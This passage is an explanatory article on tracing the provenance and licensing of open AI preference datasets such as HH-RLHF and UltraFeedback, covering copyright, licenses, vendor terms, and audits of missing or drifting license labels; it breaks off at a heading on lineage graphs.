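# Provenance and License Tracing for Openly Released Alignment Data

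## What is in an open preference dataset, and whose conditions apply to it?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a judgment of which response is better. After a language model has been pretrained to predict text from a very large corpus, developers use these datasets to steer it toward answers that people find helpful and safe. Preference datasets are one kind of alignment data, which also includes example instructions paired with good answers. Companies, universities and volunteer groups publish many of these datasets on hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, usually with a one-line license label such as "MIT" or "CC BY 4.0".

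An open preference dataset may carry a single license label even though its contents come from several sources. For example, the prompts may have come from one group of people, the responses from a commercial model, and the preference judgments from another group, with a research team assembling the file. Each contributor, including the model's provider, may have attached conditions to their part. Provenance is the record of where each part came from, who or what made it, and under which conditions. Without that record, a user cannot tell how much of the file the label covers.

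### How developers use the data

There are two main ways to train on preference data. One uses a reward model, a language model adapted to output a score for a response instead of more text. In the common version, if responses A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a lead of two points predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded judgments. The developer then trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built early assistants this way.

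Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a frozen copy of the language model from before training instead of a separate reward model. It divides each response's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the frozen copy. The logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, replaces the score in the formula above. Training then widens the gap between the preferred response's score and the rejected one's.

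Both methods use the full text of both responses, so a condition on the rejected response matters as much as a condition on the preferred one.

### One record, layer by layer

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (short for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback") is among the simplest preference datasets. Anthropic hired workers through the freelance platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Each worker opened a chat with an Anthropic model and asked for help with any text-based task. At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In separate "red-teaming" sessions, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues report about 162,000 comparisons, of which 44,000 concern harmful behavior.

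A worker wrote the prompt in each of those comparisons. In the United States, a freelancer generally keeps the copyright in original text unless a written agreement transfers it to the client, so who holds the copyright in a prompt depends on what the workers signed. Many prompts are also too short or too ordinary for copyright to protect. In a long conversation, the prompt for the fourth comparison includes everything before it, including text written by a model. Bai and colleagues also designed the task so that workers could include source material in the chat, which means a worker's question may contain an article written by someone else.

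Responses A and B came from Anthropic's own models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. Whether anyone can own text that a model wrote is disputed, but no outside vendor's terms came with these responses. That is unusual among later datasets. UltraFeedback, for example, contains scores that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to responses from many other models.

The judgment is the smallest layer. In HH-RLHF, it records only that a worker preferred one response to another. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the faintest preference and treated the rest as equal. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) take the view in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets by legal and machine-learning researchers, that dataset creators hold copyright in annotations that meet the legal requirements. A bare choice probably doesn't meet them, because copyright protects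 expression rather than facts. A written explanation of the choice is more likely to qualify. If a judge model replaces the human, its vendor's terms also apply to the judgment.

Whoever assembled the file may also have a claim to the compilation, meaning the selection and arrangement of all the records, that is separate from any claim on its parts. American law can protect a dataset as a compilation. A 1996 European Union directive adds a database right against taking the whole or a substantial part of a database, and this right can exist where copyright does not. In HH-RLHF, the compiler is Anthropic.

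The last layer is the hosting label, a line of metadata chosen by the uploader. Unlike the other layers, it gives nobody ownership of anything. The label can record a permission that the rights holder gave, but an uploader cannot use it to grant permission over someone else's text. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists HH-RLHF among the permissively licensed preference datasets then available and gives its label as MIT.

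Here the MIT label is believable, because every layer leads back to Anthropic or someone it paid. The group of workers was even small enough to trace, since about 20 of them produced some 80% of the data early in the project. The workers' agreements and any outside text they pasted in remain uncertain. By contrast, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) combines prompts from more than 13,000 members of the public with responses from 20 models by different developers, and anyone using the data must look up the terms of each model whose outputs they use.

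The layers can also be separated in practice. Wang and colleagues took most of the prompts for their dataset from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. To avoid restrictions tied to the model, they discarded ChatGPT's responses and had other models and human writers produce new ones. Replacing the responses in an existing preference dataset would require new judgments, because the old ones apply only to the responses they compare.

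### Copyright, license and contract

People who discuss dataset terms often use "license" for everything. Three different legal instruments are at work, and they bind different people.

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something original. It gives the author the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt the work, and it binds everyone. Uses that fall under an exception need no permission. The United States has fair use, a flexible test that weighs, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. The European Union has a narrower exception for data mining. Mahari and colleagues expect fair use to help less with curated training sets than with text scraped from the web. Training on a novel puts it to a new purpose, whereas a preference dataset is made only for training. This prediction is based on legal principle and assumes that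 the data is protected by copyright.

A license is permission from a rights holder, usually with conditions, and nobody has to sign it. Anyone who copies the work outside those conditions has no permission for that copying, so the default rule of copyright applies. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* settled much of this for open-source licenses in the United States. According to Creative Commons' summary, *Jacobsen v Katzer*, a programmer had published code under a free license, and a company used the code in a commercial product without following the terms. The trial court thought the license was so broad that breaching it could not be infringement. The appeals court disagreed because it read the terms as conditions on the permission. If they had been only covenants, or promises, only contract law would have applied, as Out-Law News explains. The court also rejected the argument that a license nobody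 pays for protects no economic interest.

*Jacobsen* concerned software, in which copyright was not in serious doubt. Its reasoning applies to a preference dataset only where someone holds copyright in the material. If nobody holds copyright in a response or a click, a person who ignores the license's conditions for that layer does not infringe copyright.

The vendor terms a customer accepts when using a company's model are a contract, which binds those who agreed to it. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by Mahari and colleagues, forbid customers from using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". This restriction does not depend on OpenAI owning the outputs. The standard American authority is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 appeals case about a telephone directory on CD-ROM. The court let the seller use terms in the package to restrict what buyers did with the listings, although the listings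 were facts of a kind that copyright does not protect. It reasoned that a copyright is "a right against the world", while contracts generally affect only the parties to them.

That contrast is not clear-cut. The legal scholar Thomas G. Field accepts the result in *ProCD* but finds the reasoning inadequate, because terms that come with every copy bind every possible buyer, which is close to binding the world. Other scholars warned for years that such contracts would leave little in the public domain. Rub (2020) reviewed four decades of court opinions and found that most federal appeals courts had adopted the *ProCD* approach and that the predicted harm had not followed. For datasets, then, an American court will probably take vendor terms seriously against a customer who clicked "accept". It is much harder to say whether those terms bind a stranger who only downloads the published file, a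 question Mahari and colleagues describe as disputed.

| Instrument | Where it comes from | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Arises automatically in original work | Everyone, subject to exceptions such as fair use |
| License | Permission from the rights holder | Anyone who needs that permission to use the work |
| Contract, including vendor terms | Agreement between parties | The parties, and others only in special circumstances |

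Suppose a research group generates responses with a commercial model, has volunteers rank them, and releases the dataset under the MIT license. The license covers only the rights the group holds, perhaps in the compilation and in some of the prompts. The group is still bound by the terms it accepted from the model's vendor. The vendor has not agreed to the MIT release, and a person who downloads the file sees only the MIT label.

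### The license families

Most labels on alignment data belong to a handful of families.

| License | What a user must do | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice and license text in copies | Software |
| Apache-2.0 | Pass on the license and notices; mark changed files | Software |
| CC BY | Credit the creator, link to the license, indicate changes | Creative works |
| CC BY-NC | As CC BY, and make no use aimed mainly at commercial advantage | Creative works |
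| CC BY-SA | As CC BY, and share adapted versions under the same or a compatible license | Creative works |
| ODC-BY | Credit the database, keep its notices, and pass it on under ODC-BY | Databases |
| Custom | Whatever the particular text requires | Varies |

MIT, Apache-2.0, CC BY and ODC-BY all allow commercial use. In the audit by Mahari and colleagues, CC BY-SA 4.0 was the most common license at 15.7%, and OpenAI's terms of use came second at 12.3%. CC BY 4.0 made up 11.6% and custom texts 9.6%. Roughly three in ten licenses had a share-alike condition. The researchers point out that OpenAI's terms are a contract, but they counted them as a non-commercial license for convenience. The audit's figures for "non-commercial" data therefore partly measure how much of the data came from OpenAI's models.

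The MIT and Apache-2.0 licenses were written for code and fit data poorly. The MIT license grants rights in software and its documentation, so anyone relying on it for a table of conversations has to assume that the table counts as one of these. A deeper problem also affects the Creative Commons licenses, whose conditions apply to copies and adaptations. It is not settled whether a model trained on a dataset is an adaptation of it. If it is, a share-alike condition could apply to the model. Otherwise, the condition covers only the data, and a developer who never republishes the data may have little to comply with.

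ODC-BY is the only license family in the table designed for databases, so it fits a preference dataset more closely than the others. It covers rights in the database and expressly excludes copyright in the individual contents. The license gives the example of a collection of images, each of which may need a separate license. In a preference dataset, it therefore covers the compilation but not the copyright in individual prompts and responses. ODC-BY is also explicitly a contract as well as a license, so a dataset's publisher can try to hold users to its terms even where no copyright exists. Anyone who publicly passes on the database or a derivative of it must do so under ODC-BY, a duty that Open Data Commons' plain-language summary does not mention.

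A publisher can also license the layers separately. LMSYS released the users' prompts in its Chatbot Arena conversations under CC BY and the models' outputs under CC BY-NC. A company training a commercial model therefore has permission to use the prompts but not the outputs.

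## How often are the license labels on datasets missing or wrong?

In 2023, the main hosting sites listed no license for about seven in ten widely used alignment datasets, and many of the labels they did show were wrong, according to the Data Provenance Initiative audit by Mahari and colleagues. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reports omission rates of more than 70% and error rates of more than 50%. These two rates mostly count the same datasets. On Hugging Face, about three-quarters of the "errors" are datasets that have a license the site does not show.

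### How the auditors decided which license was right

The team chose 44 collections of alignment data that developers already used heavily, containing 1,858 datasets in all. Annotators worked through five steps for each dataset:

1. They gathered every license statement on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a catalog linking research papers to code and data), in the dataset's paper, and in the collection itself.
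2. They looked for a license that the creators had given to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code. A Hugging Face label counted only if the creators had uploaded it themselves.
3. They recorded the type: a standard license, a custom text, a form for requesting permission, or "unspecified" if they found nothing.
4. They sorted the license by whether it limits use to non-commercial or academic purposes, requires attribution, or has a share-alike condition. If a dataset had several licenses, the strictest answer on each point won.
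5. They noted other facts that company lawyers weigh, such as where the text came from, whether the creator is a competitor, and whether other developers already use the data.

Suppose a dataset's creators put it under the MIT license on GitHub but under a non-commercial, share-alike license in their paper. The auditors would record it as non-commercial and share-alike. That suits a cautious company, but it also raises the number of labels that count as too permissive, because a site showing "MIT" would be counted as wrong.

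The auditors counted a license label as correct if it matched the license the dataset's creators declared. They did not check whether the creators had the rights they were licensing, and they remark that most developers seem to assume they alone own their datasets. A label counted as correct can therefore still cover text that belongs to someone else.

Counting OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial license also affects the error rates, because a dataset of ChatGPT answers that its creators released under Apache-2.0 could then count as mislabeled. The effect could be large, since 45.5% of the datasets in the non-commercial and academic group contain model-written text, compared with less than 14% in the other groups.

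The sample also provides little direct evidence about preference data. Five collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, or 92%: xP3x, the Flan Collection, CommitPackFT and two versions of Tasksource. These mostly repackage older language tasks and code as instructions. Only five collections, including HH-RLHF, contain ranked responses, and together they hold 37 datasets, or 2% of the total.

Preference datasets may well have fewer missing labels than the sample as a whole, because most are recent. In the years before 2022, 50% to 80% of the datasets in the audit had no license, compared with 12% of those from 2023.

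### What the error rates contain

Mahari and colleagues published a full cross-tabulation of their own findings against each site's labels, which makes it possible to break the rates down.

| Of 1,858 datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license recorded on the site | 1,339 (72%) | 1,289 (69%) | 1,299 (70%) |
| Site agrees with the auditors | 807 (43%) | 655 (35%) | 1,001 (54%) |
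| Site counted as too permissive | 544 (29%) | 505 (27%) | 296 (16%) |
| *of these:* restricted data, no license recorded | 374 | 217 | 256 |
| *of these:* commercial label, but auditors found no license for the data | 112 | 164 | 31 |
| *of these:* restricted data under a more permissive label | 58 | 124 | 9 |

"Restricted" here means limited to non-commercial or academic use. Read strictly, both headline figures hold only for GitHub. The omission rates on the other two sites are just under 70%, and the licenses listed on Papers with Code differed from the auditors' labels in 46% of cases.

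Hugging Face's license labels matched the auditors' findings for 655 datasets (35%), but in 395 of these cases, the site showed no license and the auditors found none. The site showed a license in the right category for only the other 260 datasets, 14% of the sample.

The disagreements are also less serious than "error rate" suggests. Of the 1,203 mismatches, 677 are datasets whose creators allowed commercial use but for which Hugging Face listed no license. A developer who avoids unlabeled data excludes those datasets unnecessarily. The auditors found a license for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that had none on Hugging Face, so an afternoon of searching would often turn up a missing license.

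In 217 of the 505 "too permissive" cases, the data is restricted and the site shows no license, so the label is missing rather than wrong. These cases count as too permissive only if "no license" is ranked as freer than "non-commercial". The auditors defend that ranking on the grounds that a dataset without a license has imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat it as open to commercial use, depending on their jurisdiction and how much risk they will accept.

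That argument is hard to reconcile with the default rule of copyright, under which a dataset released without a license carries no permission to reuse it. If "no license" is instead treated as the strictest category, the 217 cases no longer count, but 11 datasets labeled non-commercial or academic do, because the auditors found no license for them. The total falls to 299, or 16%.

The cases most likely to lead a company to breach a license are the 124 restricted datasets with a more permissive label. They make up about 7% of the sample, far below the headline figure, and all but two appeared on Hugging Face as open to commercial use. Hugging Face showed a commercial-use license for 462 datasets in total, and that label was wrong or unsupported more often than it was right. The auditors agreed with it in 176 cases (38%), found no license for the data in 164 (35%), and found a restriction in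 122 (26%).

The auditors trace much of this to people applying a GitHub repository's code license to the data. In the sample, 432 datasets had a non-commercial or academic license, but GitHub recorded no such license for any dataset.

The Initiative's follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), reports that 19% of text datasets had no license or statement of intended use on any of the three sites. This figure is closer in method to the 31% that the first audit could not resolve after searching than to the 70% missing on any single site. The samples also differ, so the lower rate is weak evidence of improvement.

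The follow-up also compares each dataset's license with the terms of its sources. Datasets with a permissive or unspecified license but at least one source with non-commercial terms held 79% of all text tokens, the word fragments that models process. Large datasets count for more in this figure, so the share of datasets affected could be quite different. For text, the restriction often came from a model vendor's ban on building competing models. The label on such a dataset may match what its creators wrote and still omit a condition on the material they used.

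### License drift from dataset to application

A company that builds on an open model usually reads its license but never sees the licenses of the training data. A group at Queen's University in Canada measured how often a dataset's license conditions carry over to the license labels of what is built from it.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected metadata for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. For models with more than 20 "likes", they searched GitHub for Python code that named the model, then parsed that code to confirm that it ran the model. This produced 136,375 software repositories linked to 6,999 models. They call the gradual loss of license conditions along these links "license drift".

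Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike license, and non-commercial terms reappeared 20.7% of the time. To decide which license changes were violations, the team used a compatibility matrix, a table showing whether the later license in each pair can coexist with the earlier one. They then checked the same links against two existing matrices.

| Link | Matrix by Jewitt and colleagues | European Union's matrix | Matrix from an earlier model study |
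|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The violation rate depends more on the legal rules in the matrix than on the data. The largest difference between matrices comes from licenses written for machine-learning models, such as OpenRAIL and the Llama Community License, which forbid particular uses and require anyone passing the model on to include the terms. The older matrices largely ignore these licenses. Under the new matrix, switching from a machine-learning license to a permissive one accounts for 85% of all model-to-application violations.

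The researchers are right that a matrix without these licenses misses real obligations. But they also read the licenses as allowing an application's code to have a different license if the model's terms are included alongside it. And code that loads a model by name need not contain a copy of the model. The 35.5% figure therefore measures mismatched labels, an unknown share of which are breaches.

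The dataset-to-model figure is more relevant to alignment data, but it has a similar weakness. Permissively licensed models trained on share-alike datasets, or on datasets under copyleft (the software counterpart of share-alike), make up 54% of the violations. These are violations only if a trained model is an adaptation of its training data, which is unsettled. Without these cases, the rate falls from 17.5% to about 8%. Most of the remaining violations involve permissively labeled models trained on non-commercial data.

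Jewitt and colleagues calculate that choosing a different license for the model would resolve 78% of the license conflicts between datasets and models. Conflicts involving non-commercial data are harder to resolve, because relicensing the model doesn't remove the restriction on the data.

### License laundering

In their next audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They described the results as license laundering, which usually means republishing data under a more permissive label than its creators gave it. They use the phrase more broadly to cover any case where a later label replaces earlier conditions or implies permissions that nobody established.

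For example, the small sentence-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labeled Apache-2.0, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no license and three have share-alike licenses. A developer who checks only the model's page won't learn about these licensing problems.

Of all the chains, 62.3% include at least one dataset, model or application with no declared license. Of the remaining 87,639 chains, in which every item has a label, 37.5% lose a license category at some step. Share-alike terms applied at the start of 15,678 chains and reached the application in 739 of them (4.7%). Permissive terms reached the application in 95.1% of the chains that started with them.

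The contrast between those last two figures is less informative than it seems, because application developers choose permissive licenses most of the time regardless of what they build on. In the 2025 audit, 91.1% of the repository licenses were permissive. An application built on a permissive dataset will therefore usually be permissive too, even if the developer never looked at the dataset. The low survival rate of share-alike terms is more informative, although it includes cases in which the law may not require the terms to carry over.

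The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset leads to a model with a license label. For example, 243 models and 1,709 applications trace back to ImageNet-1K, a collection of categorized photographs. If the same pattern holds for alignment data, clarifying the licenses of a few heavily reused datasets would help more than correcting the labels on thousands of obscure ones. The audit does not test this, since its most heavily reused datasets are for images or pretraining.

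The two audits differ on where most of the loss occurs. In the 2025 audit, the violation rate was twice as high between model and application as between dataset and model. In 2026, Jewitt and colleagues found more loss between dataset and model, where 65.4% of license categories survived, than between model and application, where 86.4% did. The results probably differ because the audits covered different models. The later audit used complete chains, which require a model that declares its training data. Many popular models with machine-learning licenses don't, so the later audit left out many of the models that drove the earlier result.

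That requirement limits every figure about chains. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare any training dataset in their metadata, so an outsider cannot make the comparison from metadata for the other 93%. The researchers do not know whether developers who disclose their data treat licenses better or worse than the rest.

### Does a missing license file cancel the permission?

A correctly labeled dataset may still lack the text and notices its license requires. Jewitt and colleagues cite their group's earlier audit of 124,278 chains, which checked whether datasets labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause) included the license text and a notice naming a copyright holder. The full license text was missing from over 96% of the permissively labeled material examined.

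Of 1,015 such datasets, 96.5% lacked the license text, and 23 (2.3%) had both items. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. The difference is probably because GitHub projects conventionally include a separate license file, while Hugging Face users mostly just fill in the label. HH-RLHF is one of the datasets with an MIT label and no license text.

The group found 58 links from a fully documented dataset to a model, but the model's files repeated the dataset's notice in only 16 of them (27.59%). The sample is small, and the search matched only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase. Also, the MIT license requires the notice only in copies or substantial portions of the licensed material, and a trained model may be neither.

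The researchers call the practice "permissive washing" and conclude that the license may not cover reuse without the license text and notices, in which case ordinary copyright would apply. If that is true of every dataset without a license file, users can rely on almost none of the MIT and Apache labels on Hugging Face.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* is the best support for this view. The appeals court treated the license's terms, including a duty to give attribution, as conditions, partly because of their wording. The license granted its rights "provided that" users met its terms, and the intellectual-property blog Filewrapper explains that California contract law treats that phrase as setting a condition. The MIT license grants its permissions "subject to the following conditions", which is at least as clear.

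According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008), the appeals court also said that ensuring the license stays with the work is one of the economic interests that copyright protects. Jewitt and colleagues report a similar ruling from 2023, in which a Milan court held that a company that broke the terms of a BSD license lost the license retroactively, which made its commercial distribution infringement.

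Both rulings concern a user who failed to comply. In *Jacobsen*, the company left out notices that the programmers had supplied. Anthropic, as the rights holder, needs no license to publish its own dataset, so it cannot breach the MIT license by omitting the text. The relevant question is whether choosing "MIT" on a web page is enough to give others permission.

An American case suggests that copyright owners are bound by the license they choose. Art Drauglis posted a photograph on Flickr under the share-alike license CC BY-SA 2.0. A map publisher put it on the cover of a street atlas, credited him on the back, and sold the atlas. He sued. In *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group, LLC* (2015), the federal district court in Washington, D.C. ruled against him because the license allowed commercial use and he had not met his burden of showing that the publisher had exceeded its terms.

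In *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group, LLC*, the court also rejected Drauglis's claim that the publisher should have included the license text or a link to it. According to Creative Commons' summary of the case, printing the name "CC BY-SA 2.0" was enough.

*Drauglis* is a limited guide to datasets for two reasons. First, Drauglis admitted licensing the photograph, so the court did not have to decide whether the label alone created a license. Second, the ruling on the missing text depended on the particular license. The Opensource.com article *What is a URI?* explains that CC BY-SA 2.0 lets a user include either a copy of the license or its identifier. The MIT license does not offer that choice, so someone who republishes HH-RLHF with only the word "MIT" attached would have a weaker defense than the map publisher had.

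Anyone republishing the data can fix that problem by adding the standard, public MIT text and Anthropic's name. A user cannot reproduce a copyright notice that the publisher never wrote, but a court seems unlikely to punish a user for the owner's omission. A developer who trains on the data without republishing it has even less to worry about, because a notice in a private copy would inform nobody. A strict reader might still take the license's phrase "all copies" to include private ones.

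The group's legal conclusion seems too strong where the rights holder applied the label. The permission probably stands, and the missing file mainly makes it harder to prove who gave permission and harder for others to pass it on correctly. Large companies may care a good deal about these problems, but the missing files do not void 96.5% of permissive labels.

A license label is valid only if whoever applied it had the right to license the data. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books copied from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label until a Danish rights holders' group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Whoever applied that label had no rights in the books, so including the full MIT license would have changed nothing. The same problem arises when a stranger copies a preference dataset to a new account, which is why the Data Provenance Initiative's auditors accepted a Hugging Face label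 only from the dataset's creators.

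## How do conditions get lost when one dataset is built from others?

The chains that Jewitt and colleagues traced begin with a dataset's own license label. The dataset may already have lost conditions by then, because many creators assemble their data from earlier datasets and from the output of other companies' models. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used open preference dataset, has a single short license label even though its creators named nearly everything that went into it.

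### What went into UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took prompts from six published datasets, had several models answer each one, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers instead of slow and expensive human annotators. The dataset has 63,967 prompts and 255,864 responses, which developers can turn into about 340,000 comparison pairs.

| Source of prompts | What it is | Prompts taken | Condition that could have come with them |
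|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations that ChatGPT users posted online | About 20,000 | Users' rights in what they wrote |
| UltraChat | Conversations in which ChatGPT played both sides | About 10,000 | OpenAI's terms |
| Evol-Instruct | Prompts that ChatGPT rewrote to make them harder | About 10,000 | OpenAI's terms; the non-commercial license on the original prompts |
| FLAN | Older language tasks turned into instructions | About 23,000, together with FalseQA | The separate license of each task |
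| FalseQA | Questions with false premises | Its whole training set | Whatever license its creators chose |
| TruthfulQA | A benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions | All of them | The Apache-2.0 notice; a warning not to test on them |

Cui and colleagues call the six sources "publicly available", but data can be publicly available without being licensed, and their description of how they built the dataset gives no license for any of the six.

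Some of these losses probably matter little. Copyright is unlikely to protect a one-line trivia question, and the team took only ten prompts from most FLAN tasks. It also left ChatGPT's answers out of the ShareGPT material. Evol-Instruct is a harder case because its creators started from Alpaca, a set of instructions that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model and released for non-commercial use. Two teams had processed these prompts with OpenAI's models before they reached UltraFeedback, and UltraFeedback's users see neither Alpaca's restriction nor OpenAI's.

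The responses bring in more companies. For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17. Three of the 17 were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard. Ten were Meta's Llama 2 models or models that others had built on Meta's work. The other four were MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B.

The terms for GPT and Llama models restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models, as Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*. If every model was equally likely to be drawn, about 43% of the prompts have at least one response from an OpenAI model, and only about one in 2,400 (roughly 27 in the whole dataset) has four responses from outside the OpenAI, Google and Meta families.

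OpenAI's GPT-4 made all the judgments. It scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, gave a written reason for each score, and wrote a separate critique with suggestions. It also wrote most of the hidden instructions that the team used to vary the models' behavior. A user who objects to OpenAI's terms would therefore have to delete GPT-4's responses and also have another judge regrade the rest.

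Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for *UltraFeedback* lists the license as MIT. That license covers only what Cui and colleagues had the right to license, such as their selection of prompts, and does not lift OpenAI's restriction on its customers. The restriction could at least have been noted next to the label.

### Copies and mixtures

Many developers know UltraFeedback through a simplified copy that Hugging Face's alignment team published as "ultrafeedback_binarized". DPO needs pairs of responses, so the team used the response with the highest overall score as the preferred one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. The copy also has an MIT label.

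The original dataset records the source of each prompt and the model that wrote each response, but the binarized copy has no fields for either. A user of the original can quickly filter out Bard's responses, while a user of the copy must first match its text against the original. The selection rule, which keeps the top response, probably also raises OpenAI's share of the preferred answers, because Cui and colleagues found that the GPT models scored best on all four aspects.

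Credit can also be lost. *Ultrafeedback* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a catalog record from TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, lists eight people as the dataset's authors, none of whom belongs to the team that created it. The record's homepage link leads to the binarized copy. Most open licenses require attribution, and anyone who relied on this record to write it would credit the wrong people.

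Later mixtures add new conditions to those they inherit. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined parts of UltraFeedback and four other preference datasets into UltraMix. They had a Llama model label every prompt for task, difficulty and quality, had a separate reward model score both responses, and kept the records that did well on these measures. UltraMix thus combines the conditions of five datasets with those of the Llama model that labeled them.

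The researchers suggest that companies often keep their preference data private because of licensing restrictions, but they did not use license as a measure for selecting records. They were already annotating every record, so adding a field for its source and license would have taken little extra work.

### NEXUS: scoring a dataset by its sources

Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research built NEXUS to find such conditions automatically. Its software agent starts at a dataset's web page and reads the linked papers and repositories. It lists the dataset's dependencies, meaning the datasets, websites, models and software used to create it. The agent collects each dependency's license or terms, then searches for that item's own dependencies, and continues until it finds no more. The result is a dependency graph linking each item to its dependencies.

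A language model then scores every item on 18 criteria, from 1 (riskiest) to 5 (safest). The criteria cover the license, limits on time and territory, personal data, and other risks such as past lawsuits. Sixteen of them have weights, which add up to 100%. The likelihood of disputes over a trained model's outputs has the largest weight, at 15%. Permission to modify the data and known disputes over the same data have weights of 10% each.

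The weighted total puts the item in a class. Class A (4.22 or more) means commercial use is generally viable. Class B suits internal research, and class C (below 3.51) means the data is unfit for any purpose, including training. Each class has numbered grades, from A-1 at the top to C-2 at the bottom. Certain low scores also limit the class, regardless of the total.

NEXUS gives each dataset an individual class, based on its own terms, and an aggregate class that takes its sources into account:

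aggregate score = Σᵢ wᵢ × min(sᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and min(sᵢ) is the lowest score on that criterion anywhere in the dataset's graph. As an example with invented scores, suppose a dataset had two sources and there were only two criteria, equally weighted.

| Invented example | Permission to modify | Absence of personal data | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own terms | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
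| Source X | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Source Y | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Lowest score in each column | 1 | 2 | **1.5** |

The dataset's own terms look perfect, but its aggregate score is 1.5, worse than either source alone, because the formula takes the worst score from each column. Adding a source can therefore lower the total but never raise it.

UltraFeedback received an individual class of A-3 but an aggregate class of C-2. Kim and colleagues trace the drop to GPT-4 and Common Crawl, a huge archive of scraped web pages. Common Crawl is not one of the six sources Cui and colleagues list, so the agent presumably reached it through one of them. An entry described only as "web data" also received C-2.

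The team ran NEXUS on 3,612 popular datasets, whose graphs contained 17,429 separate items. Of 2,852 datasets that looked commercially usable under their own terms, only 605 (21%) remained so once NEXUS considered their sources. The team also examined 25,266 direct links between an item and one of its sources. In about 65% of them, the newer item had a safer class than its source.

The team tested the agent by comparing it with lawyers on 216 datasets. Five legal experts first pooled their findings to produce an answer key.

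| | NEXUS agent | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding dependencies | 81.04% | 64.19% |
| Accuracy in finding license terms | 95.83% | 87.73% |
| Time per dataset | 53 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Cost per dataset | $0.29 | $207 |

The accuracy measure penalizes wrong additions as well as missed dependencies, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than these figures imply (over 35% for the lawyers and under 19% for the agent). The measure divides the number of correct dependencies found by the number of distinct items in the answer and the key combined. A lawyer who finds three of four true sources and adds a false one scores three out of five, or 60%, despite missing only a quarter. Still, the comparison suggests that a careful manual check by one lawyer often gives an incomplete list.

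### How much the 21% depends on the scoring

Using the lowest score makes sense because if one source forbids commercial use, permissive terms on nine others don't cancel the ban, and an average would hide it. The rule works well for deciding where a lawyer should look first, but it has several weaknesses as a measure of how much data people may use.

The most serious problem involves vague sources. NEXUS gives 2 points for personal data if an item very probably contains some, and that score limits the item to C-2. If nobody can tell whether it contains any, the score is 4 and no limit applies. A source called "web data" could reasonably get either score. Because of the minimum rule, that choice can decide the class of every dataset built on the source, even if the source contributed only a handful of records.

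This makes no difference for UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 also lowers its class. Other datasets may have been excluded from class A only because their documentation was imprecise. There is no count of how many of the 2,247 failures depend on such entries, so the 21% could be well below the share that a lawyer would clear.

Two audits could also reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset if it has no license. Kim and colleagues report 9,905 cases of improper redistribution, of which 8,268 involve sources that do not allow it. These include sources that explicitly forbid redistribution and sources whose terms a reader might interpret as granting too few rights. The agent found license terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items. The Data Provenance Initiative's auditors, by contrast, ranked unlicensed data as less restricted than non-commercial data.

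The rule also ignores quantity. A dataset that took ten records from a restricted source gets the same score as one that copied the whole source, even though deleting those ten records would fix the problem. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the graph also matter. A dependency the agent adds by mistake can only lower a dataset's class, and one it misses can only make the class look better than it should.

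All 2,852 datasets have at least one known dependency. Of the 3,612 datasets the team started from, 42% had none, so their class could not change. The 21% therefore describes composite datasets, not open data in general. The paper's chart of classes seems to give an even lower figure, with 360 items (13% of the 2,852) still in class A after aggregation. The chart also puts about two-thirds of all composite items in C-2, a share so large that the class probably does not mean the data is unfit for any purpose.

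A composite dataset's own label usually leaves out conditions that apply to something it contains. This general finding is more certain than the percentage. UltraFeedback shows how such omissions can happen without bad faith.

### Lineage graphs

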